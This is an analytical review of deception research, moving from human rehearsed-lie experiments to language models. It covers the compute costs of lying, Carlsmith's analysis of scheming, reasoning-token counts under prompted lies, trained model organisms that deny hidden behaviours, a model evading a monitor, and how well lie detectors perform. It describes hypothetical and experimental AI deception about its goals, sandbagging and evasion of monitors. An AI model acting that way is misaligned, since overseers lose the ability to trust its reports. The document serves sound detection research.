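Walczyk and colleagues argue that the amount of practice matters. People have to search for a lie they have barely learned, while the truth usually comes to mind by itself. So a little rehearsal might leave lying as hard as before or even make it harder, while a lot might make it easier than honesty. The results after three minutes of preparation and after a night of memorization fit this account fairly well. But the two experiments used different questions, measured time differently and had different truth tellers, so together they don't reliably show how the difficulty of lying changes with practice.

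The comparison group is also a problem, because all 138 students had stolen the money and the truth tellers were therefore confessing. Answering "B" when asked which envelope held the money takes less time and fewer words than denying any knowledge of it, which an innocent suspect would also have to do. Some of the gap between truth tellers and liars may therefore come from the difference between admitting and denying. We can't tell how much, because the experiment had no group that denied the theft truthfully. The comparison between the two groups of liars doesn't have this problem.

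### Signs that preparation left behind

The rehearsed liars still used more than twice as many words as the truth tellers, and Walczyk and colleagues suggest that wordy answers under time pressure could give away a prepared lie. But the unrehearsed liars were almost as wordy, and the difference between the two groups wasn't significant. Wordiness might help an examiner notice a denial, but in these results it was a poor guide to whether the person had practised it.

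Rehearsal is linked a little more clearly to contradictions. One participant, for example, said that envelope B held the money and later denied opening any envelopes. Among the people with complete data, truth tellers averaged no contradictions, unrehearsed liars 0.34 and rehearsed liars 0.59 (p = 0.055 for the difference among the three). Walczyk and colleagues suspect that the rehearsed liars had prepared answers to the theft questions without making them fit the nearby questions they would answer honestly. If so, preparation made the liars quicker but slightly less consistent, and speed and consistency may not be signs of the same thing.

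The eye-movement results depend too much on the baseline to be useful. Rehearsed liars moved their eyes less when lying than when giving general answers, but when lying on yes-or-no questions they moved them more than when answering honestly about the interview. Pupil size didn't distinguish the groups.

Walczyk and colleagues then combined the cues in a formula. With all three groups included, it classified 67% of people correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Without the rehearsed liars, it classified 84% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the first formula also had to tell the two kinds of liar apart. If we ignore those mix-ups, the first formula separated liars from truth tellers about 80% of the time. But 68% of the people in that analysis were liars, so calling everyone a liar would have been right 68% of the time, compared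 with 53% in the second analysis. The formula therefore improved on calling everyone a liar by about 12 percentage points with the rehearsed liars included, and by about 31 points without them. Both formulas would probably do worse on new suspects, because the researchers chose the cues and fitted the formulas on the same people they then classified.

### What listeners notice

Larger reviews give a less detailed picture of preparation. *Paraverbal indicators of deception* (Sporer and Schwandt, 2006) pooled studies of nine features of speech. Liars tended to speak at a higher pitch, take longer to answer, make more speech errors and speak for less time. The effects were small, and only two of the nine were reliable when larger studies were given more weight. Many also varied with how much the speaker had prepared. Walczyk and colleagues report that when Sporer and Schwandt reviewed nonverbal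 behaviour a year later, they found too few studies that had manipulated rehearsal to make a comparison. There is reason to think that preparation changes the signs of lying, but for most signs there is not enough evidence to say by how much.

The evidence is better on whether preparation helps liars fool people. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, found 15 studies in which experimenters varied how much time speakers had to prepare. Listeners were worse at telling lies from truths when the speakers had planned what to say (d = −0.144), and planned messages seemed more truthful (d = 0.133). Both effects are statistically significant but small. For scale, listeners' usual accuracy of 54% corresponds to a d of about 0.40.

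The second effect, greater credibility, helped honest speakers as well as liars, because speakers in these studies planned both honest and false messages. The drop in accuracy matters more to an examiner, because it means that preparation made lies harder to distinguish from the truth.

Comparisons between studies are less clear. Listeners judged 55.5% of messages to be true in studies that gave speakers time to prepare, against 56.3% in studies that didn't, so planned messages seemed slightly less honest. Accuracy was lower with preparation on one measure and very slightly higher on another. I would trust the experiments that varied preparation directly, because separate studies differ in many other ways, but the disagreement between the two kinds of evidence is another reason to treat the effect as small.

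"Preparation" in these studies means any time at all to get ready, which is usually much less practice than telling a story for years. High stakes may also cancel the benefit of preparation. In the 20 studies that varied motivation, lies were somewhat easier to detect when the speaker badly wanted to be believed (d = 0.171), an effect about as large as that of preparation and in the opposite direction.

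### Was there much to hide?

One might reply that rehearsal can't make lies much harder to detect, because liars already behave much like honest people. DePaulo and colleagues (2003), in *Cues to Deception*, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had no link to lying or only a weak one. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, a 2011 meta-analysis, calls the behavioural differences between liars and truth tellers "minute at best".

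That is right about many single cues but too broad as a general claim. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, caution against generalising about nonverbal behaviour from that 2003 review. Matsumoto and Hwang (2020) cite a later meta-analysis in which combinations of cues identified lies with nearly 68% accuracy. What people say also tends to be more informative than how they look. According to Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, truth tellers typically report more details than liars (d = 0.55). The delay in computer-timed tasks was even larger before practice.

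How much evidence of lying rehearsal can remove depends on what the examiner measures. It removes little from facial cues, which are weak to begin with, but it could remove most of the large effect found when answers are timed to the millisecond. Its effect on the detail in a story is harder to predict. A liar who prepares can add some details, but DePaulo and colleagues also found that liars' stories contain fewer ordinary imperfections and unusual contents, and polishing a story could easily remove more of both.

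The reply doesn't support the argument from cost either. If unrehearsed liars already show so few delays and slips, a quick, calm answer is weak evidence of honesty, whether or not the speaker could have rehearsed.

### When the liar starts to believe it

The liars discussed so far knew that they were lying, but someone who tells the same story for long enough may become less sure. Their memory of the truth could fade, or they could start to believe the false version, and either could happen without the other. A man who has claimed for years that he resigned might forget what his boss said when firing him and still know that he was fired.

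In Pickel's *When a Lie Becomes the Truth* (2004), eyewitnesses who had invented a false description of a culprit they saw on film later described the culprit less accurately when they tried to tell the truth. In *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, people planned lies about events that had never happened to them, told such lies, or did both. Telling a lie raised their belief in the event more than preparing it did. Polage's *Fabrication Inflation Increases as Source Monitoring Ability Decreases* (2012) links this kind of increase in belief to difficulty working out where a memory came from, for example whether one lived through an event or only described it.

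These experiments make it plausible that some liars come to believe their lies, but we can't tell how many from an increase in average belief. Everyone might have become slightly less certain that the event never happened, in which case they would all still be lying, or a few people might have become convinced that it did happen and so stopped lying.

The rehearsal experiments also provide some evidence on whether liars come to believe their lies, though they weren't designed to. After the interrogation in the mock-crime study, Walczyk and colleagues gave everyone a questionnaire with the 19 questions about the interview and asked for the truth. The average score was 16.6 correct, with a standard deviation of 1.45. Someone who had come to believe all nine of their lies could have scored at most 10. Given that average and spread, no more than about six of the 138 people can have scored that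 low, and quite possibly nobody did. These liars had told their story once, within a half-hour session, so the result provides little evidence about someone who has told one for years.

In Morgan's experiment, people had worked much harder on the false version, but when asked for the truth, they could still switch to it about as fast as for an event they hadn't rewritten. Hu's trained liars also still answered quickly and accurately about their real identities. The main hint of interference in a connected story comes from Foerster's alibi experiment, where people were slower to tell the truth than to lie, but that could have happened without any change in what they believed.

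I think a liar would probably come to believe a false self-description much more easily than a made-up story about a week's holiday in California, though none of these experiments tested this. The human shop assistant who secretly favours one supplier has no single memory that would settle whether they do. Each time they recommended that supplier, they could probably have given another reason, such as faster delivery, and after enough denials those reasons might seem like the whole explanation.

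If the shop assistant did come to believe the denial, it would be easy to maintain only because it was no longer a lie. A perfect lie detector would correctly clear the assistant, even though the shop might still be steering customers to the same supplier. To find the problem, the examiner would have to compare what the assistant says with what they recommend.

Telling a lie easily, however, doesn't show that the liar believes it. Morgan's and Hu's participants knew the truth throughout, even when withholding it no longer slowed them much.

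## Where a language model pays for a lie

The human experiments measured effort mainly by response time, which works differently in a language model. The model generates each token (a word or part of one) with one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the network's layers. A dense network uses all its weights in every pass, so it does the same amount of arithmetic whatever the answer. If an examiner asks the shopping assistant whether it favours a supplier and it gives a one-word reply, a false "no" takes as much computation as an honest "yes". Longer inputs take more arithmetic, whether the answer is honest or false.

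So a lie can cost a model something in three other places:

- **Reasoning tokens.** The model can write out more working before it answers. Every extra token takes another forward pass, so this uses real time and computation.
- **Steps within a pass.** The layers run one after another. If some of them work out whether to lie, fewer are left for other work, even though the total arithmetic stays the same.
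- **Storage in the weights.** Training can build in the lie, or the decision to tell it, and this takes up capacity that could have held something else.

### How much fits into one pass

A model that doesn't write out its working can only tell lies it can work out in a single pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit by breaking a network into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers. They count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel don't lengthen the chain. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add both pairs at once, and adding 4,096 numbers takes 12. By this count, one pass through Google's Gemma 3 27B has at most 11,662 steps.

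Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. But an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by generating a token. The model therefore has to write out part of any calculation too long for one pass.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

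depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values representing each token, S is the length of the input in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 values per token and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling d adds four steps per layer, so only adding layers makes a model much deeper. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

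### Carlsmith's ten steps

Carlsmith uses a similar idea to estimate how much computation scheming takes. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If the model needs at least ten of those steps to conclude that it should do well in training for the sake of some later goal, and can't start on its task until it has finished, it loses at least 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task.

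Carlsmith compares this with the storage a schemer might save by having a simpler goal. He estimates that a concept like honesty takes up at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He finds it hard to believe that a saving of that size would outweigh a loss of 0.1%, so he thinks the extra reasoning probably puts schemers at a disadvantage overall.

His steps can't be the elementary operations in the formula. A network with 1,000 layers, 16,384 values per token and the same long input would have about 90,000 such operations, and ten wouldn't be enough even to add up one token's values. If each step of reasoning took a whole layer, ten steps would use 1% of the layers. The 0.1% figure therefore illustrates how small the share might be, and the true share could easily be ten times larger.

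Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and has three doubts about it. The first is that a network can do many things in parallel. If it can start on the task while still deciding to scheme, the ten steps don't delay the task.

Carlsmith also points out that a model with some form of memory might not have to repeat the decision in every pass. An ordinary transformer gets only part of this benefit. If one pass reaches the decision at layer 10, later passes can read it only from layer 11 onwards. To have the decision available from the first layer, the model has to write it down, or training has to put it into the weights. He notes that it then takes up storage.

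The remaining doubt is about recurrent models, which feed their internal state back through the network and so have more steps available. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by refining a whole block of it over many rounds. The model's longest hidden chain of computation has at most 23,571 steps if people can understand what passes from one round to the next, and at most 608,016 if they can't. A model like that could do a lot of extra computation on a lie without any of it appearing in readable text. Sheffield and colleagues report that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They suspect that a deeper architecture contributed, but the cause is unclear.

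Even if the 0.1% figure is right, it may not matter much. Carlsmith himself suspects that such a small difference could disappear among other influences on training, such as when the developers stop it. He was also asking whether training would select against schemers, not whether an examiner could catch one. Using up ten steps does harm only if the model needed them for something else. Saying "I want to find you the best product" takes little of a large network's capacity, so the examiner would probably see no difference.

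### What memorizing the answer changes

Suppose the shopping assistant has no prepared story. When the examiner asks about its aims, it might write out that it prefers one supplier, that admitting this would lead to retraining, and that it should therefore talk about helping customers. If fine-tuning has paired thousands of such questions with the finished answer, the model no longer needs to write out this reasoning before it answers.

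Some of the reasoning behind a lie may move from written steps into the forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to do in a single pass the reasoning it would otherwise write out in several steps. They note that this doesn't make the network deeper, so it only works for reasoning that fits into the existing layers. A decision to deny one fact probably fits. If the false answer is memorized, the model may not need to make that decision. It may only have to recognise the question and give its usual reply, as an honest model with a standard answer does.

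The rest of the work happens during training, when computers run the examples and adjust the weights. This is the one-time cost F in the formula for the cost of a rehearsed lie, and it is over before the examiner asks anything. The weights must then store the result permanently, but if a short false story takes up about as much room as Carlsmith allows for a concept, it fills a tiny fraction of a large model. Neither the training nor the storage makes the answer slower.

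Memorizing a false answer doesn't necessarily remove the computation needed to hold back the truth. If the assistant's denial is a guarded lie, keeping its preference for the supplier out of the answer may take some computation in every forward pass. That computation wouldn't show in the timing or the written reasoning, so an examiner would have to look for it inside the network.

### Three models with instructions to lie

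Reasoning tokens are the easiest of the three burdens to measure. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) counted them in Gemma-4-e4b, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-3.5-9b. They wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some required the model to apply a rule, some asked about facts (for example, how most people define fraud), and some asked what a person should do. For each question, they told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care whether an answer is true. They also told it to think carefully, step by step, and then reply with a single letter.

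The models mostly did as they were told. At least 99.9% of answers were correct under the truth instruction, and 96% to 98% were wrong under the lie instruction. Morales and colleagues left out the exceptions and analyzed between 11 and 20 full rounds of the questions per model. The ratios below compare typical (geometric mean) numbers of reasoning tokens:

| Model | Truth compared with lie | Lie ÷ truth | Indifference ÷ truth | Correct answers under indifference |
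|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% fewer tokens | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer tokens | 2.0 | 2.1 | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer tokens | 3.1 | 4.0 | 41.2% |

These differences are large compared with Carlsmith's 0.1%. Qwen did about three times as much reasoning to choose a false letter as to choose the true one.

The figure for Gemma probably understates the gap because it leaves out the answers Gemma gave without reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning on 28.4% of questions when telling the truth, but on only 5.8% when lying. Counting those answers as zero tokens would raise its ratio from 1.1 to very roughly 1.5.

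The type of question also mattered for Gemma. Lies took 22.7% more tokens than the truth on questions about applying a rule, but there was no significant difference on questions of fact. Morales and colleagues suggest that the factual questions needed too few reasoning steps for a gap to appear. A question about the model's own goals looks more like a question of fact, so a small model might show little difference in token use there even without rehearsal. But GPT-OSS used about twice as many tokens for lies as for the truth on every type of question, and none of the 210 questions was about the model itself.

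An examiner who cannot read a model's reasoning could still check whether it reasons more when it lies. Response time closely tracked the number of reasoning tokens for the two models that ran on local computers, and somewhat less closely for GPT-OSS, which ran online. As of September 2026, OpenAI's API also reported how many reasoning tokens a model had used, though it hid the text.

That wouldn't be enough to catch a liar, though. Morales and colleagues compared averages over the same questions under different instructions, and they didn't test whether a token count can identify a single false answer. An examiner who asks the shopping assistant about its aims has no honest answer to compare the count with, and the same problem arises with a human suspect's response time.

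### What the extra tokens were for

Morales and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning and found several kinds of extra work. The models often identified the correct answer first, ruled it out, and then chose among the three wrong ones. Gemma sometimes ranked the lies by how sweeping they were, and Qwen compared how plausible they would sound. The models also worked out what it means to play a liar and checked that their chosen answer fitted the role. Qwen's reasoning sometimes included the possibility that the instruction was a test of its safety training. These examples don't show how many tokens each activity used.

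A rehearsed story would make most of this work unnecessary. The assistant would have only one false answer, so it wouldn't have to choose among several. It also wouldn't have to interpret an unfamiliar role. Training that had rewarded the false answer would give it less reason to treat the lie as a possible violation of that training. It might still recall the truth before denying it, but if the question had become a direct cue for the denial, even that step could disappear from the written reasoning.

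Results from the indifference instruction suggest that much of the gap didn't come from lying. Morales and colleagues had expected this instruction to produce the fewest tokens, because someone who doesn't care about the truth has no need to find it and hold it back. Instead, it produced about as many tokens as lying in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and significantly more in Qwen. Perhaps the models used extra tokens to play an odd role, whether or not the role required a falsehood.

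GPT-OSS provides the best evidence for this. Under the indifference instruction, it gave the correct answer 76.1% of the time but used about twice as many tokens as when it played a truth-teller. False answers can't explain most of that increase.

However, indifference was a poor control. A model choosing at random would have been right 25% of the time, and none of the three came close to that. Gemma was right so rarely that it seems to have been avoiding the truth, as a liar would. The instructions also told the model both to think carefully and not to care about being right, and GPT-OSS sometimes used tokens on this contradiction. A better control would give the model an equally strange role that requires true answers.

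Some evidence suggests that models reason longer when they deceive, even without an assigned role. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple games in which they could send the other player a message before acting. Nobody told the models to deceive, but every one misrepresented its actions in some conditions, usually more often when doing so was useful. Models that were better at reasoning tended to do it more. According to Morales and colleagues, a later analysis of four of these models found longer reasoning in the trials where they misrepresented their actions.

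This makes it less likely that role-playing explains everything. But it doesn't show that the deception took extra work, because a model that happens to think for longer may be more likely to notice that a false message would help. The models also made up these lies during the game, so we can't learn much from the result about a lie that a model has told thousands of times.

### Deceptive answers that don't hold

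A false answer may also be unstable. Even if it takes no extra tokens, the model may easily slip back to the honest one. *Think Before You Lie* tested models on moral dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work or correct the mistake and lose a raise. Deceptive answers reversed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, had the model generate its reasoning again, or added small random changes to its internal values.

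The researchers also stopped the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at that point. When the final choice was deceptive, it tended to appear later and take longer to become permanent.

Lies took more reasoning in Morales's experiment, while longer reasoning went with more honesty in *Think Before You Lie*. Morales and colleagues told the model whether to lie and measured how long it reasoned, whereas *Think Before You Lie* varied the amount of reasoning and let the model choose whether to lie. Both results would make sense if honesty is the model's usual response and going against it takes extra work.

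*Think Before You Lie* proposes that deceptive answers are unstable because they occupy smaller regions of the model's internal space, so a small disturbance is enough to move the model out of them. A simpler explanation is that deceptive answers were less common. The models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they had to answer immediately. If a model answered every dilemma at random, with an 80% chance of honesty, asking it again would reverse four in five of its deceptive answers and only one in five of its honest ones, even though neither kind would be inherently more stable.

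One of the paper's other tests is less open to this objection. The researchers took the internal states from two pieces of reasoning that had led to the same answer and gradually blended one into the other. In Gemma 3 12B, all 192 honest pairs kept their answer along the whole path, compared with 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. In Qwen 3 4B, every pair kept its answer. With the most added noise, 172 honest and 164 deceptive pairs still kept theirs, a difference small enough to be chance. This is some evidence that deceptive answers are more fragile inside the network, but it isn't equally clear in every model.

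Gemma's reasoning often gave little sign that it would choose to deceive. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the reasoning up to the point where it revealed the decision and predicted what Gemma would choose. It correctly predicted 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones. Half of the decisions in the sample were deceptive, so when Gemini predicted deception, it was right about 95% of the time.

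These dilemmas are also quite different from lying about oneself, because the models recommended a deceptive act in someone else's situation and didn't have to say anything they represented as false. The results show which choice a model tends to return to, but they don't directly show how well it can keep up a lie.

### Would either cost survive fine-tuning?

Neither study trained a model to lie, and Morales and colleagues say that learned deceptive policies still need testing. They suspect that a model without the usual training in honesty might need little effort to be untruthful, because untruthfulness would not go against its tendencies.

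Whether the extra reasoning tokens persist probably depends on what the training rewards. If the examples go straight from the question to the false answer, the model learns to answer without reasoning first. If training rewards only the final answer and lets the model reason first, it might keep writing about whether to admit its preference for the supplier, and the gap in reasoning tokens could remain. Developers who also reward short reasoning, perhaps just to save money, would tend to remove that gap.

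The instability of deceptive answers seems even less likely to persist on questions that the training covered. If deceptive answers are easy to dislodge because honesty is the model's usual response, then making the denial the usual response should reverse the pattern. Generating the answer again would mostly produce the same denial. *Think Before You Lie* raises the possibility that training models to follow instructions made deceptive answers fragile. If so, further training could presumably remove that fragility.

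Rewording the question might still work if the model had seen only one version of it. It is less likely to work on the shopping assistant, which has answered thousands of customers who each asked the question in their own words.

Researchers could test these predictions fairly easily by fine-tuning one copy of a model on a false account of its goals and another on an equally long true account, using the same number of examples. They could count each copy's reasoning tokens and measure how often rewording or noise changes its answer. The second copy is necessary because memorizing any answer, true or false, should make that answer quicker and more stable. If the two copies behaved alike on the practised questions, the lie would no longer take more reasoning or be less stable than the truth on those questions.

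## How training can build in a false self-description, and whether it still shows

A false account of a model's goals can get into its weights in at least three ways. Developers can train a standard self-description into a product, so that everyone who asks gets much the same answer. Experimenters can train a model to do something and then deny it, to test lie detectors on a case where they already know the truth. Or it can happen by accident, when a model that already has a hidden goal keeps giving the answer that training rewards until the answer becomes a habit. The shopping assistant's denial would have arisen this third way. This is the most worrying possibility and also the hardest to study, because researchers lack examples of highly capable models that strategically lie about their goals, as Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?*.

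### The developer's standard answer

Many chatbots have a set way of talking about themselves. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured how set it is on one topic, namely whether models deny having preferences or experiences. The test, called DenialBench, covered 115 models with about 40 conversations each. Each conversation went like this:

1. The model says what creative-writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment.
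2. The model writes a response to that prompt.
3. The model describes what its thinking was like during the writing, and rates it on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional".

Another language model then judged whether the replies in steps 1 and 3 contained a denial.

Most models (84 of 115) denied having preferences or experiences in at most a quarter of their conversations at both steps. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, however, did so 82% to 95% of the time at both steps. For other models, the denial rate depended heavily on the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 5% at the first step to 85% in the survey, and Kimi-K2.5 went from 2.5% to 100%. Seven models made frequent denials at the first step and far fewer in the survey.

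So a model can give a standard answer almost every time to one kind of question and almost never to another. We would expect this if training had linked the denial to particular cues, such as words about experience. But a model could also have a consistent view that it has favourite prompts but no experiences, which would give it good reason to answer the two questions differently.

DeTure also found that an early denial strongly predicted a later one. Models that denied having preferences at the first step also denied in the survey 52% to 63% of the time, compared with 10% to 16% for the rest. DeTure takes this as a sign that denial training is stable. But the figures pool all the models. Seven models that often denied at both steps account for about 280 conversations, and the whole dataset has only 298 conversations with a denial at both steps. Much of the link could come from a few models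 that nearly always deny, and an early denial might do little to make any particular model more likely to deny later.

DeTure, an independent researcher and the paper's only listed author, uses the models' outputs to infer how they were trained. Denial rates are similar among models from the same developer, which suggests a deliberate policy but doesn't show what the developer rewarded in training.

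Whether the denials are false is disputed. DeTure argues that a model misrepresents itself if it says it has no preferences and then picks a prompt. But a model that has to name a prompt will name one, whether or not it has preferences in the sense it denied. DeTure doesn't claim to know whether any model is conscious. A fixed true answer would produce the same results in this test, so DenialBench is evidence here only that a self-description can be very stable across conversations.

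### Could training keep the denial and drop the goal?

For the accidental route, Carlsmith suggests that training might fix the stored conclusion "do well in training" in place and remove the goal behind it. He adds that a model might not store this conclusion at all, since it could work it out again whenever it needed to.

The suggestion makes sense for the goals he had in mind, which concern what happens after training. Such a goal affects the model's reward only by leading it to do well in training. Once the model does well without relying on the goal, the goal no longer adds to its reward, so later training could overwrite it.

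Training would not necessarily overwrite an unused goal. Carlsmith estimates that a concept takes up very little room in a model, so removing one would free almost no space, and the goal might survive for a long time.

The shopping assistant uses its goal when it chooses which products to recommend. If the people who rate its answers don't notice this steering, their ratings won't train the assistant to stop. Training could still make the denial independent of the goal, so that a careful lie becomes automatic.

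For an examiner, this is worse than the case Carlsmith describes. The denial would have become true if training had removed the preference for the supplier, but if training had only separated the preference from the denial, the steering would continue and the denial would give fewer signs of it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an experiment fairly close to the accidental route. Farquhar and co-workers trained a model to summarise loan applications using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs receive. They deliberately biased the data so that the model received higher rewards for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities in more critical language, which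 got past the monitor and still influenced the final decision.

So training can produce concealment without anyone asking for it. It is much less clear whether the model knew it was concealing something. It might have planned to mislead the monitor, or it might just have learned to write more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess the latter, because the training task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

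### How to tell a reflex from a belief

Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it carries on in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned response. Researchers can test a model in a similar way by changing what the listener seems to know. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

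A false self-description can also be sincere. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its instructions, that it was a different model called Qwen. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity without convincing evidence or something close to a jailbreak. By contrast, when they gave it fictional roles from an honesty test called MASK, it almost always went back to being Gemini once they said it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself.

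They considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, and rejected this because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. That doesn't rule it out, because an obedient model would have more reason to stop pretending than to stop being what its instructions say it is. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that a model knows the truth about itself whenever it says something false.

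A reflexive denial creates a different problem for detection. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers might mislead people, but inspecting the table wouldn't reveal which ones, because it stores true and false answers in the same way. A real network does much more than look up answers, but the more completely it has memorized a particular denial, the more that denial resembles an entry in the table.

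This matters for the model organisms on which researchers test lie detectors. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and warn that many of them may not be lying at all:

- For three families, the makers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One group of makers wrote that its models, which deliberately do badly on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".
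- For another three, the makers gave some evidence of belief, but the models could still have learned a direct link from inputs to outputs. In one family, the models give hints about a secret word that never appears in their training data.
- The remaining family had the best evidence. Its models secretly assume that the user is a man or a woman, and their makers checked that this assumption affected answers to new questions.

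Many of these organisms are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which also describes itself unreliably. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama about four habits it had not been trained to have, such as making up citations. It confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If a model confesses to things it doesn't do, its denials are poor evidence of what it believes.

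Earlier results with these organisms are therefore hard to interpret. When a detector missed a trained denial, it may have failed to detect a lie, or the model may not have been lying. Even when a detector flagged a denial, it may have picked up on something else about the fine-tuning.

### Thirteen models that deny what they do

Cooney and colleagues built their own organisms to avoid this problem. For each one, they did roughly the following:

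1. They wrote instructions that described a hidden behaviour, when to show it, and how to respond to direct questions about it.
2. They had another model write about 2,000 questions. Some called for the behaviour, and others were borderline cases that showed where it should stop. They also added ordinary trivia questions so that the model would stay normal in other respects.
3. They had the original model answer all the questions with the instructions in view, and had a third model make small corrections.
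4. They removed the instructions and fine-tuned the original model on the corrected answers, including the reasoning. The model then followed the instructions without seeing them.

They did this for seven behaviours on two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One organism makes up academic citations in answers about AI safety, and another deliberately gets maths questions wrong if they are in English. A third secretly assumes that every user is a woman, and a fourth that every user is a man. This should have produced 14 organisms, but one of the Qwen 3.5 versions didn't lie consistently enough for Cooney and colleagues to train their detectors on it. So even this much rehearsal doesn't always produce a stable false account, although the same behaviour did work on the slightly newer model.

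The organism that assumes its users are women uses the feminine form of the verb when someone asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. When someone asks whether it thinks the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows the user is female and writes, "I should deny knowing the user's gender in my text output". It then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

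Cooney and colleagues told the model to reason in this way and then trained it on that reasoning, so that they would have some evidence of what the model believed. The organisms therefore can't show whether a trained denial still needs to be worked out in reasoning tokens, or how much reasoning would remain if training had rewarded only the final denial.

Cooney and colleagues accept that the written reasoning might not reflect what happens inside the model, so they also tested whether the hidden belief carried over to new tasks. They wrote questions that didn't ask about the user's gender but whose answers could depend on it. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time. An earlier organism that was supposed to treat users as men did so 49% of the time. The organisms that get maths wrong reasoned about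 doing so on 94% of new maths questions. Even a perfect organism wouldn't reach 100%, because a model can answer some of these questions properly without using the hidden belief.

This is good evidence that the organisms learned more than a set of answers, but weaker evidence that they are lying when they deny knowing the user's gender. A model could have unconnected habits of using feminine verbs and of saying that it doesn't know the user's gender. The reasoning is the main evidence that the two are connected, and the training produced it.

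### What happened to the detectors

Cooney and colleagues tried four detectors. Two were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values as it processes text.

- The Apollo probe learns from the model's internal values while it completes factual statements, under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model, "did you lie in the last message?", and reads its internal values at the yes-or-no reply.
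- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and uses how strongly the model leans towards yes on each one.
- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer and rates how likely it is that the model lied.

They first tested the detectors on prompted lying, in which a model's current instructions give it a reason to lie about trivia. Across 31 models, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on trained lying, using the organisms. The table gives median balanced accuracy and the ranking score (AUROC), and guessing scores 0.5 on both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly passes. The ranking score is how often the detector rates a randomly chosen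 lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Trained | Ranking score: prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is partly because Cooney and colleagues had removed any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which left the answers that were easiest to judge. If a model had memorized its denial and gave it without any reasoning, the judge would have very little evidence.

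All three detectors got much worse, but the exact size of the drops is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues say the prompted figures come from the same models, but their model-by-model results for the two original Qwen models differ somewhat: 0.84 and 0.95 for the Apollo probe, 0.88 and 0.93 for the Did-You-Lie probe, and 0.76 and 0.80 for unrelated questions. Based on those results, the Did-You-Lie probe's score fell more than the table suggests, and the unrelated-questions detector's score fell less.

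Part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the detectors' cut-offs, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector would flag only 1% of ordinary answers. If a detector still wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 means that it catches about 31% of lies, and 0.52 means that it catches about 5%. The Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about three times in four, so its scores held some useful information about the organisms' lies, even though it almost never flagged an answer at that cut-off.

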